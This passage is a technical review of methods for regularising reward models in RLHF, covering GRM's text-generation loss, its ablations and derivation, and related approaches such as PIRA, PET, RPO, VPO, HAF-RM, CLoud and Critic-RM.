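A log-probability can't be above zero, so the sigmoid in this expression lies between one half and one. It is 0.68 for a five-token reply with a log-probability of −7.5, and one to within rounding error at $\ell_c = -300$. The unusual loss is therefore close to the standard SFT loss multiplied by $\beta$, and the effective weight on the response's log-probability in the total loss is $\alpha\beta = 0.001$.

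This weight applies to each token separately, so a long response adds more to the loss than a short one. At the same −1.5 per token, a chosen response of 1,000 tokens would add 1.5 and one of 20 tokens would add 0.03. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't depend on length in this way. A value of $\alpha$ that suits short chat replies may therefore be too high for a dataset of long documents.

The formula as printed uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over its tokens. Training code often divides this sum by the number of tokens, which would make the term far smaller. In the example, the mean log-probability is −1.5, so multiplying by $\beta$ gives −0.15 and the loss is 0.77. Multiplied by $\alpha$, this adds only 0.0077 to the total. The sigmoid also reduces the gradient more in this range, so the effective weight on the mean log-probability is about 0.0005. Anyone reimplementing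 GRM needs to know which convention it uses before copying its $\alpha$, because in the example the gradient on each token's log-probability differs by a factor of several hundred between the two.

Yang and colleagues also trained GRM with the standard SFT loss, where $\alpha$ is itself the effective weight. They tried 0.005 and 0.001 and found that 0.001 worked better overall. That matches the effective weight of 0.001 in the summed calculation, but it doesn't show that their code uses sums, because 0.001 is also closer to 0.0005 than 0.005 is.

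### LoRA and the other settings

In the main experiments Yang and colleagues used Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral, both in versions tuned to follow instructions. They trained them with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the backbone's original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the corrected matrix is

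$$W' = W + \frac{s}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $s$ is a fixed scale. Only $A$ and $B$ train. One of them starts at zero, so the corrected model is identical to the original at the first step.

GRM uses a rank $r$ of 32 and a scale of 64, so the correction is multiplied by 2. If $d$ is 4,096, the original matrix has 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 262,144, or 1.6% as many. The optimiser needs to store gradients and running averages only for $A$ and $B$. Removing the correction gives back the starting model exactly, so with LoRA even the DPO version doesn't need a second copy in memory, though it still needs the extra computation.

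LoRA itself limits how much preference training can alter the backbone. The product $BA$ responds to at most 32 directions in its input, so the adapted matrix gives the same output as before for any input perpendicular to all of them. The final hidden states can still change a lot, because many such matrices act one after another. The ordinary reward models in the main experiments also used LoRA, so any gain from the text-generation loss was in addition to whatever protection LoRA already gave. A comparison with unrestricted fine-tuning might have shown a different gain.

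The remaining settings are conventional. The learning rate is $10^{-5}$, each batch has 16 pairs, and the code cuts off inputs after 1,024 tokens. Training lasts two passes over the data. Yang and colleagues chose two because the loss on a held-out 1% of the training set levelled off during the second pass and didn't improve in a third. Most reward models get only one pass, but a second may be safe here because LoRA trains few weights.

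They also trained one larger model without LoRA, updating all the weights of Meta's Llama 3 8B on a public collection of about 700,000 preference pairs. They considered full fine-tuning more prone to overfitting, so they made a single pass over the data, with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ and batches of 512. Inputs could be up to 4,096 tokens long.

### Changing one part at a time

Yang and colleagues found that $\alpha$ mattered more than any other GRM setting. On the 2-billion-parameter model, both $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ gave lower accuracy on the out-of-distribution sets than the values between them. At 0.1, the 200-token response above would contribute 3 to the total loss, compared with about 0.69 from the Bradley-Terry term for a pair with equal scores, so the backbone would mainly learn to imitate chosen responses.

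The table below compares the other changes. It gives the percentage of pairs that Gemma 2B reward models ranked correctly on the same three test sets as before: held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback (UF), HHH-Alignment (HHH) and MT-Bench (MT).

| Training method | UF, 40K pairs | HHH, 40K | MT, 40K | UF, 400K pairs | HHH, 400K | MT, 400K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
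| GRM, default SFT loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| GRM, standard SFT loss, α = 0.005 | 69.7 | 72.4 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 77.6 | 72.8 |
| GRM, standard SFT loss, α = 0.001 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 72.0 | 73.3 | 80.2 | 73.6 |
| GRM, pretraining text | 70.8 | 74.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 79.2 | 74.3 |
| Regulariser on the score, no language head | 69.5 | 70.0 | 69.6 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 70.7 |

None of these figures has an error bar. HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons, so a two-point difference is four or five pairs, and only the larger gaps in those columns are meaningful.

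With $\alpha = 0.001$, the standard SFT loss does about as well as the default. It is slightly ahead on all three sets with 400,000 pairs, and ahead on one and behind on two with 40,000. The sigmoid is therefore a convenience that lets the versions share the same $\alpha$, and a developer using only the SFT version could leave it out. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.005 lowers HHH-Alignment accuracy from 80.7 to 72.4 with the smaller dataset, which removes most of the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. The method works over a range of weights, but the range isn't wide enough to choose one without checking it.

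#### Which text to predict

The SFT loss can change the backbone's features as well as preserve them. It has no term that refers to the original hidden states, and it can fall as the model moves away from them towards the style of the chosen responses. Yang and colleagues list this adaptation to the preference data as one of the loss's advantages. GRM's gain could therefore come from protecting pretrained features or from extra learning from the text of good answers.

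To help tell these explanations apart, one experiment replaced the language head's training text with passages from RedPajama, an open collection of web pages, scientific papers and books, while the reward head went on learning from preference pairs. It used as many passages as training pairs. RedPajama text carries no information about which chatbot responses people prefer, so any benefit should come from preserving the backbone's general abilities or making overfitting harder.

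With 400,000 preference pairs, using pretraining text for the text-generation loss worked about as well as using chosen responses. It scored 79.2 against 79.8 on HHH-Alignment and was 0.9 points ahead on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, it was still about level on MT-Bench but scored 74.5 against 78.7 on HHH-Alignment. That 4.2-point gap is half of GRM's gain over ordinary fine-tuning on that set. The chosen responses seem to add something when preference data are scarce, though a difference of about nine pairs on one test set is weak evidence. The result with 400,000 pairs is stronger support for the original motivation, since the text-generation loss helps even when its text has nothing to do with preferences.

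For practical use, Yang and colleagues prefer the chosen responses because the developer already has them and they resemble the prompts and responses that the reward model will score.

The last row of the table shows results for a regulariser that doesn't use the language head. It adds $-\log\sigma(r(x, y_c))$ to the Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes up the scores of chosen responses. Yang and colleagues obtained it by simplifying the adversarial objective that motivates GRM. The term made little difference with 40,000 pairs and gave mixed results with 400,000. Adding a term that rewards the chosen response therefore isn't enough by itself to improve results reliably, at least when the term acts on the score and doesn't directly constrain the hidden states.

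#### The shape of the reward head

GRM and ordinary fine-tuning use different reward heads. The ordinary model has a single linear layer. GRM's default head has a linear layer with 1,024 outputs, then a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), then a second linear layer that produces the score. On a backbone with hidden states of 4,096 entries, GRM's head has about 4.2 million weights, compared with 4,096 for the ordinary head. Some of the differences between the first row of the table and the GRM rows could therefore come from the head.

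Two other results suggest that the head isn't the main cause. Yang and colleagues also trained GRM with a linear head, for which a smaller $\alpha$ of 0.001 worked better. With Gemma 2B and 40,000 training pairs, this version scored 69.5 on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs that covers chat, safety and reasoning. The ordinary model, which also has a linear head, scored 64.5. The linear version of GRM also beat the default version in three of four RewardBench comparisons and was 0.1 behind in the fourth. The two versions use different values of $\alpha$, so those comparisons don't isolate the effect of the head, but they give no sign that GRM needs a nonlinear one.

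Making the head deeper had no consistent effect either. Adding a linear layer and a ReLU slightly raised the MT-Bench and RewardBench scores but lowered the HHH-Alignment score.

### What GRM costs, and a rival approach

In *PIRA*, Xue (2025) groups hidden-state regularisation with uncertainty estimates and adversarial training, and calls such methods "often complex and difficult to apply in practice".

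GRM is fairly simple to train. It requires training one model, whereas the ensembles that Yang and colleagues compared it with required three. It needs no data beyond the preference pairs, and its default version adds one loss term and one important setting to tune. Training on 40,000 pairs with one graphics card took about 30 hours for a 2-billion-parameter reward model and about 94 hours for a 7-billion-parameter one. Yang and colleagues don't report separate times for GRM and ordinary fine-tuning, so the extra time is unknown, but the size of the language head gives an idea of it. The published 8-billion-parameter GRM has 8.03 billion parameters, and a version without the language head has 7.5 billion, so running the head on a token adds roughly 7% to the computation of a forward pass. The share is larger for Gemma 2B, which has a large vocabulary and a small backbone.

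Scoring a response takes one pass through the backbone and the reward head, as in an ordinary reward model. Code that also computes the language head's output and then discards it wastes a little time.

GRM is awkward to load because standard software libraries have a ready-made class for a backbone with a single scoring layer, but not for one with both a reward head and a language head. Users of the 8-billion-parameter model have to download a separate code file. Ray2333 advises them to verify that the reward head's weights have loaded, because a head with random weights would still return a number for every response, and nothing in the output would show that the number was meaningless.

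Ray2333 also offers a version that avoids the problem. It keeps the trained GRM backbone frozen and replaces both heads with a new linear reward head, trained from random weights on the same 700,000 pairs. This version loads with the standard class and scores 86.1 on RewardBench, compared with 87.0 for the full GRM and 84.7 for an ordinary reward model with the same starting model and training data.

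A plain linear head on frozen GRM features does better on average than an ordinary reward model whose features and head were trained together, and more than half of GRM's advantage remains when its own reward head is replaced. This indicates that much of the benefit is in the hidden states, as the theory requires. The comparison isn't fully controlled, since a different group trained the ordinary model. The version with the new head also scores lower than that model on safety (86.1 against 87.8).

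Xue's own proposal, PIRA, changes the input and keeps the loss the same. An ordinary reward model reads only the prompt and the response, and has to learn from the data that its task is to score them. PIRA adds an evaluation instruction before them, such as a request to assess the response's logical flow and internal consistency. A backbone that can already follow instructions may then represent the response's quality in its last hidden state before the reward head has learned anything. A language model wrote the instructions and people checked them. Training uses a randomly chosen instruction for each pair.

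PIRA scores each response under up to six different instructions and averages the results. For each instruction, it also averages up to twelve runs of the reward head with dropout, which sets a random share of the head's values to zero, and it varies that share between runs. The twelve runs of the small head add about 7% to the time, but each instruction needs its own run of the backbone, so six instructions take six times as much computation as one. The full version of PIRA therefore needs much more computation than GRM to score each response.

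Most of PIRA's gain comes from the instruction, which takes little compute. On Llama 3 8B, the instruction alone raised accuracy on a cleaned set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from 64.3% to 73.0%. Adding all the averaging raised it only a little further, to 75.5%, though it also made the predictions more stable. The instruction helped other methods too. Xue tested a reward model made by averaging the weights of three training checkpoints. Its mean accuracy over six datasets was 65.5% without the instruction and 69.3% with it, close to PIRA's 69.8%.

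Apart from its instructions, PIRA also protects the backbone by training the reward head at a learning rate 500 times higher ($5 \times 10^{-4}$ versus $10^{-6}$). The head can then move away from its random start before the backbone changes much. This is a gradual version of training the head first, the remedy that Kumar and colleagues tested on images. Xue chose it partly to keep the backbone from forgetting what it learned in pretraining. The ablations don't vary the learning rates, so it is unclear how much this contributes.

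Xue ran no experiment against GRM, and the two papers use different training data, so their accuracy figures don't show which method is better. A developer could combine an evaluation instruction with GRM's SFT loss, because the instruction changes the backbone's input and the loss changes its training. Scoring a response would still take only one run of the backbone.

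## The adversarial derivation of the text-generation loss

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for GRM's extra loss, feature distortion and over-optimisation. Over-optimisation arises because a reward model trained only on preference pairs can overrate responses that no labeller compared, and a policy trained against it will tend to find them. One remedy is to anticipate that policy while training the reward model and keep down the scores it could reach. Yang and colleagues derive a DPO loss and an SFT loss from this idea in an appendix, although GRM itself departs from the derivation at the last step.

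### Fitting preferences against an adversary

The derivation begins with a reward model that has to fit the preference pairs while keeping low the best value any policy could get out of it:

$$\min_r \Big\{ L_{\text{BT}}(r) + \gamma \max_\pi J(r, \pi) \Big\}, \qquad J(r,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The policy $\pi$ is the adversary, and $\gamma$ sets how much its value counts. $J$ is the usual objective of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, averaged over prompts. Without the penalty, the adversary would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring string of tokens, which might well be gibberish. The penalty also gives the inner problem an exact solution. Define

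$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

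Substituting this into $J$ gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximises $J$, and the maximum is $\beta \log Z(x)$.

The difficulty is $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. But $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same whichever response $y$ appears in the equation for the reward, so it can be averaged over any convenient set of responses. Yang and colleagues average over a calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, an idea they take from Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. It is a fixed distribution of responses whose average reward is zero. The reward drops out of the average, leaving

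$$\max_\pi J(r,\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The reference model doesn't depend on the reward, so its term is a constant. If the calibration policy produces the chosen responses in the dataset, the rest is $\beta$ times the SFT loss on those responses. (In both papers an intermediate line has $\log Z$ in place of $\beta \log Z$. The final line is correct in both.)

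To get the DPO loss, Yang and colleagues split the Bradley-Terry loss into shares of $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and rewrite the second share using the equation for the reward. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on a difference between two rewards, so $Z$ cancels, and the result is the DPO loss of $\pi^*$. The whole objective becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{BT}}(r) + \alpha\, L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi^*) + \gamma\beta\, L_{\text{SFT}}(\pi^*).$$

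At this stage the DPO term adds nothing, because it is the Bradley-Terry loss in different notation, with the same value and gradient. The adversary affects the loss only through the SFT term. Yang and colleagues then let the weights of the two terms vary independently, and GRM sets the DPO weight to zero by default.

The derivation also accounts for a factor of $\beta$ in GRM's default loss, which is close to $\beta$ times the standard SFT loss for long responses. If the log-probabilities are summed over tokens, GRM's $\alpha$ of 0.01 corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.01.

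### A case with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A labeller preferred the first to the second, and nobody has labelled the third. If $\beta = 1$ and the reward model currently scores them 1, 0 and 2, then $Z = 0.5e + 0.3 + 0.2e^2 = 3.14$, and dividing each term by $Z$ gives the optimal policy.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal policy | Bradley-Terry gradient | SFT gradient |
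|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | −0.27 | −0.57 |
| Rejected | 0.3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Never labelled | 0.2 | 2 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

The last two columns show how each loss changes as a response's reward rises. For the SFT term the formula is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r(y)}\big[\beta L_{\text{SFT}}(\pi^*)\big] = \pi^*(y) - \mathbb{1}[y = y_c].$$

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't involve the third response, so training on it leaves that reward at 2, even if the score is wrong. Gradient descent on the SFT term lowers that reward, because $\pi^*$ gives the third response a probability of 0.47. A single step of size 1 on the SFT term alone would change the three rewards to 1.57, −0.10 and 1.53, which ranks the chosen response first. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the SFT term lowers the third reward by only about 0.005 per unit of step size, but in this example no other term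 opposes the decrease.

The gradient would be the same if the third response's score of 2 were accurate. The method can't distinguish an inflated score from an accurate one, so it lowers both when the data don't cover the response. Reinforcement learning researchers call this pessimism. Its drawback is that a policy trained on the resulting rewards may miss good responses that nobody labelled.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use a similar example to explain what an SFT loss does when training a language model with DPO. Their dataset has one comparison, in which response *a* beats response *b*. It has no data on response *c*, which is the worst of the three. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the probability of *b* is zero, so a model that produces *a* half the time and *c* half the time has the same loss as one that always produces *a*.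 Adding the SFT loss on *a* leaves the model that always produces *a* as the only solution.

### Where GRM leaves the derivation

Using chosen responses as the calibration policy requires their average reward to be zero, and nothing in GRM's training enforces this. In the example, the chosen response has a reward of 1. The best policy's value is $\log 3.14 = 1.14$, but the formula with the calibration policy gives $-\log(0.43/0.5)$, or 0.14. The difference of 1 is the chosen response's reward, which the derivation treats as zero.

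This gap is easy to close. The original objective needs some anchor, because without one it has no minimum. Subtracting 10 from every score leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged and lowers the adversary's value by 10, and training could repeat this forever. But the anchor doesn't have to be a condition on the reward model. Liu and colleagues subtract a baseline policy's average reward inside the objective, so only the difference between the adversary's value and the baseline's matters. With chosen responses as the baseline, this gives the same SFT loss without an assumption about the mean. In the example, the relevant value is then $1.14 - 1$, so 0.14 is the right answer.

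A much bigger problem is that GRM replaces $\pi^*$ with a separate language head. In the derivation, $\pi^*$ is computed from the rewards, so any change in a reward changes $\pi^*$, and the gradient of the SFT loss goes straight to the rewards. The language head has its own weights, and its probabilities aren't a function of the reward head's scores.

In the three-response example, raising the unlabelled response's reward from 2 to 5 raises its probability under $\pi^*$ to 0.95, so the gradient pushing its reward down doubles, from 0.47 to 0.95. By contrast, if the language head still matches the reference model, the SFT loss has a gradient of −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the three responses' logits (the unnormalised log-probabilities), whether the reward is 2, 5 or 500. These gradients act on the probability of writing the response. They change its reward only if the resulting update to the backbone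 alters the hidden state that the reward head takes as input, and the derivation doesn't determine the direction of that change.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they "relax the relationship" between the reward and the policy, but say that the shared parameters still capture some of the correlation between them. Even if they do, the derivation can only motivate the choice of loss, not explain why GRM works. The explanation has to come from what the loss does to the hidden states, such as limiting feature distortion or overfitting. The experiment with pretraining text fits this reading, because the adversarial argument gives no reason to expect that predicting web pages and book passages would help.

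#### Keeping only the reward model

Yang and colleagues also considered staying closer to the derivation by dropping the language head and writing everything in terms of the reward:

$$L_{\text{BT}}(r) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_c)\big] + \gamma\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log Z(x)\big].$$

This leaves the adversary unchanged. They rejected it because $Z$ takes too much compute to calculate. A developer could estimate $Z$ by sampling responses from the reference model and averaging $e^{r/\beta}$, but at $\beta = 0.1$ a response that scores one point higher counts about 22,000 times as much. A few rare, overrated responses could make up nearly all of the sum, and a small sample would usually miss them.

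So they left $Z$ out. The remaining term, $-\gamma\,r(x,y_c)$, can fall without limit and would soon outweigh the Bradley-Terry loss, so they put the reward through a log-sigmoid. The result, which they call positive regularisation, is the regulariser on the score that did little for accuracy on the three test sets discussed earlier. On RewardBench, with 400,000 training pairs, it raised the 2-billion-parameter model's score from 68.2 to 69.8, while GRM with a linear head reached 71.5. With 40,000 pairs it lowered the score by 1.3 points, whereas GRM raised it by 5.

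These results are a poor test of the adversarial objective, because $Z$ was the only part of it that involved unlabelled responses. In the example, positive regularisation has a gradient of −0.27 on the chosen response's reward and zero on the other two, so it does not lower the inflated reward of 2. A reward model can also bring the positive regularisation term close to zero by adding a large constant to every score, which does not change any ranking.

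#### Training against a real adversary

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) avoids $Z$ differently. Its method, PET, fine-tunes a reward model already trained on preference pairs. At each step it samples several responses to a prompt and picks the one that the current reward model scores highest. It then lowers that response's score relative to responses from a reference policy, while a Bradley-Terry term keeps the model consistent with the labels. The adversary is best-of-n, so there is no inner policy to train. In the three-response example, a best-of-4 adversary would pick the unlabelled response 59% of the time, compared with 20% for the reference policy, so the gradient on that response's reward would be 0.39. Unlike GRM's gradient, this one reaches the reward directly, as it was meant to in the original derivation.

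On a standard Reddit summarisation task, PET raised the share of best-of-n summaries that beat the human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also ran PPO on the PET reward with no KL penalty. The resulting policy moved far from the training data but still performed about as well as the alternatives or better, including the DPO-plus-SFT method of Liu and colleagues. However, PET requires generating text during reward training, which is far slower than reading it.

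Later work on other kinds of adversarial training is consistent with this. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that adversarially trained reward models produced policies that a language-model judge preferred and that drifted less from the starting model. The reward model with the strongest adversarial training had a higher loss on held-out data than the ordinary one, but its policies were better, so held-out loss would have been a bad way to choose a reward model.

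### What the theory proves for policies

The gap between the reward and the language head disappears when the model being trained is itself the policy. In DPO, the language model's own probabilities define the reward, so $\pi^*$ is the language model, and an SFT loss acts directly on the implicit rewards. Liu et al. (RPO) and Cen et al. (VPO) both published this combination of DPO and an SFT loss in May 2024. Cen et al. regard the two as the same approach with different calibration policies.

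Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of any other policy $\pi$ that the data cover. Let $V$ be the average true reward of a policy, and suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and $R$. With $N$ comparisons, and suitable settings for the weights,

$$V(\pi) - V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

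with high probability. The quantity $\iota$ grows with the complexity of the set of possible reward models and with the confidence required. The coverage coefficient $C$ compares two errors: how wrong a reward model can be about $\pi$'s responses, and how wrong it is on the pairs in the dataset. If the data contain responses like those of $\pi$, then $C$ is small. What matters for over-optimisation is that $C$ involves only the policy $\pi$ in the comparison. The data don't have to cover every bad response that a policy could stray towards.

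The bound shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, but it starts out very large. With $R = 5$, $C = 1$, 95% confidence and the simplest possible set of reward models, it takes about 90 million comparisons to bring the bound below 5, the largest possible gap. With $R = 1$ it takes fewer than a thousand. The theorem is therefore evidence that the method behaves correctly as data accumulate, but it gives no useful figure for a real dataset.

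The theorem also applies to a slightly different problem, in which the policy is chosen first and then the worst reward model for it. The loss that developers can minimise reverses this order. Liu and colleagues prove that both orders give the same policy if the set of reward models meets a condition close to convexity. Roughly, for any two reward models in the set, there must be a third whose loss against every policy is no higher than a weighted average of theirs. Linear reward models satisfy this condition.

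Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, object that large language models don't meet the convexity conditions in practice. They prove that without such conditions DPO plus SFT loses its main guarantee, that the amount of data needed depends only on how well the data cover the one comparison policy. Their method replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with a function that penalises unfamiliar responses more heavily. Their proof is a worst-case result, so it shows that DPO plus SFT can fail on some problems but not how often it fails on real ones.

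Liu and colleagues' experiments slightly favour the SFT term. They trained each of two 7-billion-parameter chat models with DPO and with RPO, and GPT-4 compared the answers on 150 held-out prompts per model. RPO won 56% to 44% with one model and 54% to 46% with the other. The standard error with so few prompts is about four points, so neither result is clearly different from a tie. RPO was also ahead for both models on MT-Bench and on AlpacaEval 2.0, another chat benchmark, which makes a small real gain more likely. The clearest effect was on the log-probability of chosen responses, which fell steadily under DPO and stayed notably higher under RPO. An SFT loss on those responses should keep their log-probability higher whether or not the answers improve.

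Cen and colleagues saw a larger difference on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after 1,000 training steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady. Cen and colleagues also proved that VPO's policy has the best worst-case value over all reward models that fit the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. This makes the pessimism precise, and the method doesn't need to estimate how uncertain any particular reward is.

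Their bound on the policy's shortfall also shrinks with $\sqrt{N}$, but it assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed features. In a reward model, that would mean a linear head on a frozen backbone. The hidden states couldn't change, so a regulariser would have nothing to preserve, and the theorem can't explain a benefit that depends on how the backbone trains.

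## Generating solutions, policies and critiques as the auxiliary task

GRM's language head predicts chosen responses largely because every preference dataset contains them. Training on other text might do more to help the backbone judge quality. Researchers have trained scoring models to write correct solutions, to favour good responses as a policy would, and to explain what is wrong with a response. The choice of text seems to affect how heavily a text-generation loss can be weighted, and in one experiment training on the wrong text gave worse results than having no text-generation loss.

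### The input itself, and correct solutions

Text-generation losses in fine-tuning are older than chatbots. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, introduced the first GPT model and fine-tuned it on tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another. Each task needed a new output layer, just as a reward model does. During fine-tuning the language head went on predicting the tokens of the input, with half the weight of the task loss:

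$$L = L_{\text{task}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{text}}.$$

The text-generation loss helped on the larger datasets but not on the smaller ones. Feature distortion would suggest the opposite, because a smaller dataset leaves more directions uncovered. GRM's in-distribution advantage does follow the expected pattern, shrinking as the amount of preference data grows.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained something closer to a modern reward model, a verifier that estimates the probability that a solution to a school maths problem is correct. A language model wrote many solutions to each training problem, and a solution counted as correct if it reached the right final answer. The verifier trained on both correctness and a language-modelling loss on solutions did better than one trained on correctness alone. Cobbe and colleagues reasoned that a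 model which understands how solutions are written should be better at telling good ones from bad. On this view the verifier learns something useful from the text, whereas the feature-distortion argument claims only that training on text preserves features the model already has.

### A policy loss on the language head

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, trained the language head on the same preferences as the reward head. Their loss adds a DPO term to the Bradley-Terry loss:

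$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{DPO}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.2.$$

HAF-RM and the DPO version of GRM both add a DPO term to the Bradley-Terry loss, but HAF-RM gives that term about 20 times as much relative weight. Before weighting, both terms start near 0.69, so DPO initially supplies about a sixth of HAF-RM's total loss.

The motivation is that an ordinary reward model gets too little supervision. The Bradley-Terry loss acts on one hidden state per response, while the DPO loss depends on the probability of every token and so sends a gradient through the hidden states all along the response. But the labels contain no more information than before, because a preference pair records only which response was better. DPO spreads that one judgement over all the tokens without indicating which were good.

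A mathematical argument in an appendix adds little. It first shows that joint training gives a better language head than any language head on a backbone trained only for scoring, which is unsurprising and doesn't concern the scores. It then bounds the error in the hidden states, but the bound favours joint training only if one unmeasured term outweighs two others, which the proof doesn't establish.

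The experiments used a separate reward model for each of five preference datasets, which had about 8,700 to 47,600 training pairs each. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five datasets.

| Backbone | Ordinary reward model | DPO model as an implicit reward model | HAF-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 69.5 | 68.6 | 74.1 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 67.1 | 69.8 | 71.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 73.2 | 75.9 | 76.5 |

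HAF-RM beat the ordinary reward model in 13 of the 15 comparisons. On the instruction-tuned Mistral, it was only 0.6 points ahead of plain DPO. DPO did best on one safety dataset with each of the three backbones.

Differences in training may account for some of these gains. With the Mistral models, HAF-RM had a learning rate three times that of the ordinary reward model. The Phi-2 comparison used equal rates and still showed a gain of 4.6 points, so the learning rate can't explain all of the gains. Liu, Shen and colleagues found that the Bradley-Terry loss alone trained slowly, and that adding the DPO term reached the same loss in a fraction of the time. All models had a limit of 3,200 steps, so the ordinary ones may have needed longer. The faster training also led to faster overfitting, and HAF-RM needed early stopping. Regularisers usually reduce overfitting, so this suggests that the DPO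 term works at least partly as extra training on the task.

HAF-RM's gains on unfamiliar data are uneven. The team tested each reward model on other datasets of the same type, chat or safety, where HAF-RM gained between 0.9 and 2.3 points on average. They also tested on related parts of RewardBench and reported average gains of 8.35, 6.79 and 7.80 points for the three backbones. But the 8.35 for Phi-2 is the sum of five gains, and their mean is 1.67. The means for the two Mistral models, which are the ones with unequal learning rates, depend heavily on a few very large gains, including one of 32.8 points after training on the smallest dataset.

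HAF-RM was also better at choosing among sampled responses. With four responses from Phi-2, it picked the one that GPT-4 Turbo ranked highest 33.8% of the time, against 27.4% for the ordinary reward model and 25% for a random choice. With eight responses from Mistral, the figures were 18.2%, 16.0% and 12.5%. In PPO experiments, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on HAF-RM's scores. For chat, the margin grew during training, but for safety, the preference appeared mainly in the middle of training.

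Another experiment is relevant to GRM's derivation, which assumes that a reward head and a language head stay correlated when they share a backbone. Liu, Shen and colleagues compared responses from HAF-RM's language head with those from a separate DPO model of similar quality. HAF-RM's reward head favoured its own language head's responses over the DPO model's by a larger margin than an independent reward model did. Scores from the two reward models aren't on a common scale, so the size of the difference is not very informative, but its direction is consistent with the assumption. The result is also a mild reason for caution, because a reward model that overrates the text its own language head would write could mislead a policy trained from the same backbone.

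### Critiques written before the score

A language head can also learn to write critiques. Some models use critiques only in training and then score responses directly. Others write a critique of each new response and include it in the reward head's input.

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLoud, a reward model that writes a critique of each response before scoring it. This lets CLoud do some of its reasoning in text, whereas an ordinary reward model must do all of it in a single pass through the backbone. Training combines an SFT loss on example critiques, one for each response, with a Bradley-Terry loss on scores computed from the prompt, the response and the model's own critique. On RewardBench, CLoud raised accuracy by 4.65 points with an 8-billion-parameter backbone and by 5.84 points with a 70-billion-parameter one. It also chose better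 responses in best-of-n sampling.

CLoud needs good critiques for training, and these usually come from a stronger language model. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Critic-RM, which removes the need for a stronger model. Llama 3.1 70B writes ten critiques of each response, each with a score out of ten. The method keeps a preference pair only if the chosen response has the higher average score, so the remaining critiques agree on average with the human label. The same model then either summarises the critiques or ranks them and keeps the best two.

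To derive the loss, Yu and colleagues treat the critiques $z_c$ and $z_r$ of the two responses as hidden variables. If $q$ is the distribution of critiques that the model writes and $p^*$ is the ideal one, then

$$-\log p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)\big] + \text{KL}(q_c \,\|\, p^*_c) + \text{KL}(q_r \,\|\, p^*_r),$$

where each score $r$ is computed from a response together with its critique. Nobody knows $p^*$, so Yu and colleagues use the filtered critiques as samples from it. They also reverse the direction of the KL terms, which turns those terms into an ordinary SFT loss on the filtered critiques. The reversed terms no longer give the bound, so the derivation motivates the loss without proving that it is right.

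The two losses need different amounts of training. Critique writing improves with more varied examples, while reward models overfit after about one pass. Critic-RM therefore changes the weights over time:

$$L = \lambda(t)\,L_{\text{critique}} + (1-\lambda(t))\,L_{\text{BT}}.$$

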